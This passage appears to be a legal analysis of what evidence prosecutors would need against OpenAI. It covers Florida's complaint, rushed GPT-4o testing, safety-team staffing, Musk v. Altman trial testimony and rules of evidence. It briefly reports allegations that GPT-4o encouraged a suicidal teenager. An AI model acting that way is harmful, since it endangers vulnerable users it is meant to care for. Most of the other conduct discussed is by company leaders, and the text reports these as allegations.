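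The state's lawyers made some mistakes with this material. They dated the pledge to 2022 instead of 2023 and described it as 20% of OpenAI's computing power, leaving out the words "to date". They also wrote that the rushed review of GPT-4o led Sutskever and Leike to leave. Both left within days of the launch, but that doesn't establish why. Sutskever gave no reason, and Leike publicly cited priorities and compute.

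A more serious limit is that Florida pleaded almost everything except the defendants' own public statements "upon information and belief". This means the state believes the allegations but doesn't claim to know them first-hand. Many of the footnotes cite *The New Yorker* and other press reports.

According to Florida's complaint, Leike emailed OpenAI's directors that the company was "prioritizing the product and revenue above all else", with alignment and safety third. Florida took this from the magazine, and the original email would be very valuable to prosecutors if they obtained it. It would show what the directors knew, and because Leike seems to have written it while he still worked at OpenAI, prosecutors could use it more easily than his public farewell. Its criticism is still general, however.

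Florida also alleges that Altman assured directors in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved certain features of GPT-4, when it had not approved all of them. The state says that in 2023 he told a colleague that the company's lawyers had said another model didn't need a safety review. When asked about this, the general counsel wrote that he was "confused where sam got that impression". If the documents support these claims, they would be stronger evidence than any resignation, because they concern specific reviews and a specific executive. Altman could say that he had misunderstood the lawyers, and OpenAI might argue that the general counsel's message is privileged.

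Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google release and cut months of testing to one week. The state also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. OpenAI has acknowledged that the launch was stressful but denied cutting corners.

Private plaintiffs have made similar allegations. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overruled the safety team and that OpenAI cut months of testing to a week. One of the claims is negligent undertaking, which means taking on a protective task and doing it carelessly. Under that theory, a company's promises about testing could count against it even if no law required the tests.

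The best-known private case is Raine v. OpenAI. Adam Raine, who was 16, killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design, failure to warn and negligence, among other claims. Their lawyers have pointed to the shortened testing of GPT-4o and to Sutskever's resignation the day after its launch as signs that OpenAI knew it was taking a risk. OpenAI denied causing the death, saying in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

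Several lawsuits repeat the allegation about one week of testing, but the repetition doesn't make it better supported. The account comes largely from *The Washington Post*'s July 2024 report, and lawyers copy useful paragraphs from one another.

The lawsuits could produce better evidence later. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brings together a group of them in San Francisco, which should let plaintiffs seek the same testing records once instead of case by case. Test schedules and messages about the launch date would show whether safety staff asked for more time, how much, and who refused.

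### What witnesses said under oath

Elon Musk, an OpenAI cofounder, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, claiming that they had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. The case went to trial in federal court in spring 2026, and a few witnesses discussed safety staff.

Rosie Campbell, a former member of the AGI Readiness team, testified for Musk. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on products. In late 2024 she learned that her team would close. Its members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She told the jury that OpenAI would have difficulty achieving its mission without such work.

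On cross-examination, a lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said the mission didn't necessarily need it. OpenAI could use the exchange to argue that it needed products to pay for the chips, including those its safety researchers used.

Campbell's testimony is better evidence than a farewell post, because she gave it under oath and faced cross-examination. But her team only gave advice, and she reportedly did not mention any skipped tests or refused requests. Piedmont Exedra also gives the date of Superalignment's closure as the end of 2024, which is about seven months too late, so a prosecutor should work from the transcript.

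Natasha McCauley, an OpenAI director until November 2023, testified by video, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Her testimony bears on whether directors could oversee safety, since a reporting line to the board is of little use if the board gets unreliable information. Her account ends before OpenAI created its present safety committee, so it can't show whether the problem continued.

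Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely said none was required. Schizer said a board should not tolerate that from a chief executive. His answer is an opinion about what boards should do and doesn't prove that the release happened that way. Piedmont Exedra reports that Coates, one of OpenAI's experts, said Schizer's testimony was repeatedly wrong.

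Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's chief futurist, testified about a meeting in February 2018 at which Musk spoke to 50 or 60 employees, according to The American Bazaar (2026). In KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), an employee, evidently Achiam, says Musk called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety. This helped OpenAI argue that Musk was not a strong advocate of caution, but it has no bearing on how OpenAI staffed its safety teams six years later. On that point, the company has more useful testimony from Zico Kolter, who said in the same month as Achiam that the board's safety committee had twice asked for a model to be delayed.

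The jury sided with OpenAI but did not decide whether safety teams had enough compute or whether Altman skipped a review. Musk said he would appeal. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The verdict doesn't bind state and federal prosecutors because they were not parties to the case.

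### What prosecutors would still have to prove

Florida's theory requires more than carelessness, because to convict someone of aiding a crime, prosecutors there must generally prove that the defendant consciously intended the crime to happen and did something to help. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting. An understaffed team of threat reviewers would suggest neglect rather than intent.

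Florida also punishes manslaughter by culpable negligence, which involves reckless disregard for human life. Evidence about staffing and ignored warnings would fit that offence much better than aiding and abetting, the only one Uthmeier mentioned in his announcement. Public nuisance and consumer-protection claims don't require proof that the company intended the harm, which may be one reason most states have chosen civil law.

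Prosecutors would also have to connect the weak oversight to the harm. More staff might have made a difference if, for example, OpenAI's software had flagged Ikner's account before the shooting and the alert had sat in a queue because the team was too small. If the software never flagged the account, additional reviewers would have had no alert to read.

The connection is closer in the case of a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI employees had seen the shooter's conversations months earlier and that some had urged leaders to alert the police, but leaders decided against it. OpenAI said it had banned the account but had not seen the credible and imminent threat that its policy required before it would alert the police. A prosecutor would still have to show that the police, if alerted, would probably have prevented the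 attack.

The connection is weaker for GPT-4o. The team that OpenAI reportedly gave only a week for testing was looking for catastrophic risks. Giving it more time might not have revealed that the model would encourage a suicidal teenager, unless the people testing for that were also rushed. Florida's list of five people who used GPT-4o with devastating results doesn't include Ikner, so the rushed launch may have nothing to do with the shooting that prosecutors are investigating.

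A prosecutor couldn't simply give a jury a magazine's report that Superalignment got 1–2% of OpenAI's compute. The article is hearsay twice over, because the reporters are repeating what anonymous people told them. OpenAI's own compute logs could be admitted as business records if a witness or certificate confirmed how the company kept them. A researcher could testify about requests they had made or seen, but not about office rumours.

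OpenAI can't withhold the logs by claiming a privilege against self-incrimination, because corporations don't have one. Its employees do, and can refuse to testify about their own conduct. Prosecutors may also be able to use what the company gives to civil investigators. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court allowed the government to use answers from a civil case in a criminal one, but warned against bringing a civil case solely to collect evidence for a prosecution. Alabama's subpoena could therefore matter to prosecutors elsewhere. If anyone at OpenAI destroyed records to obstruct an investigation, that could be a separate crime, much easier to prove than aiding a murder.

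Judges might exclude even genuine records. Prosecutors in federal court can't prove that a defendant did something by showing that it behaved badly on another occasion, and Florida has a similar rule. They couldn't use Superalignment's shortage of chips in 2023 to argue that OpenAI is a careless company and so must have been careless in 2026. They could still use a past warning to show that the company had been alerted to a danger, if the warning concerned much the same one.

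When deciding whether to charge, prosecutors can consider a company's whole record on safety, including material that a jury would never see. But under Justice Department policy, federal prosecutors should bring a case only if they believe the admissible evidence will probably be enough to convict. They would need that evidence of a crime before the ECCP's questions about money, independence and turnover would matter.
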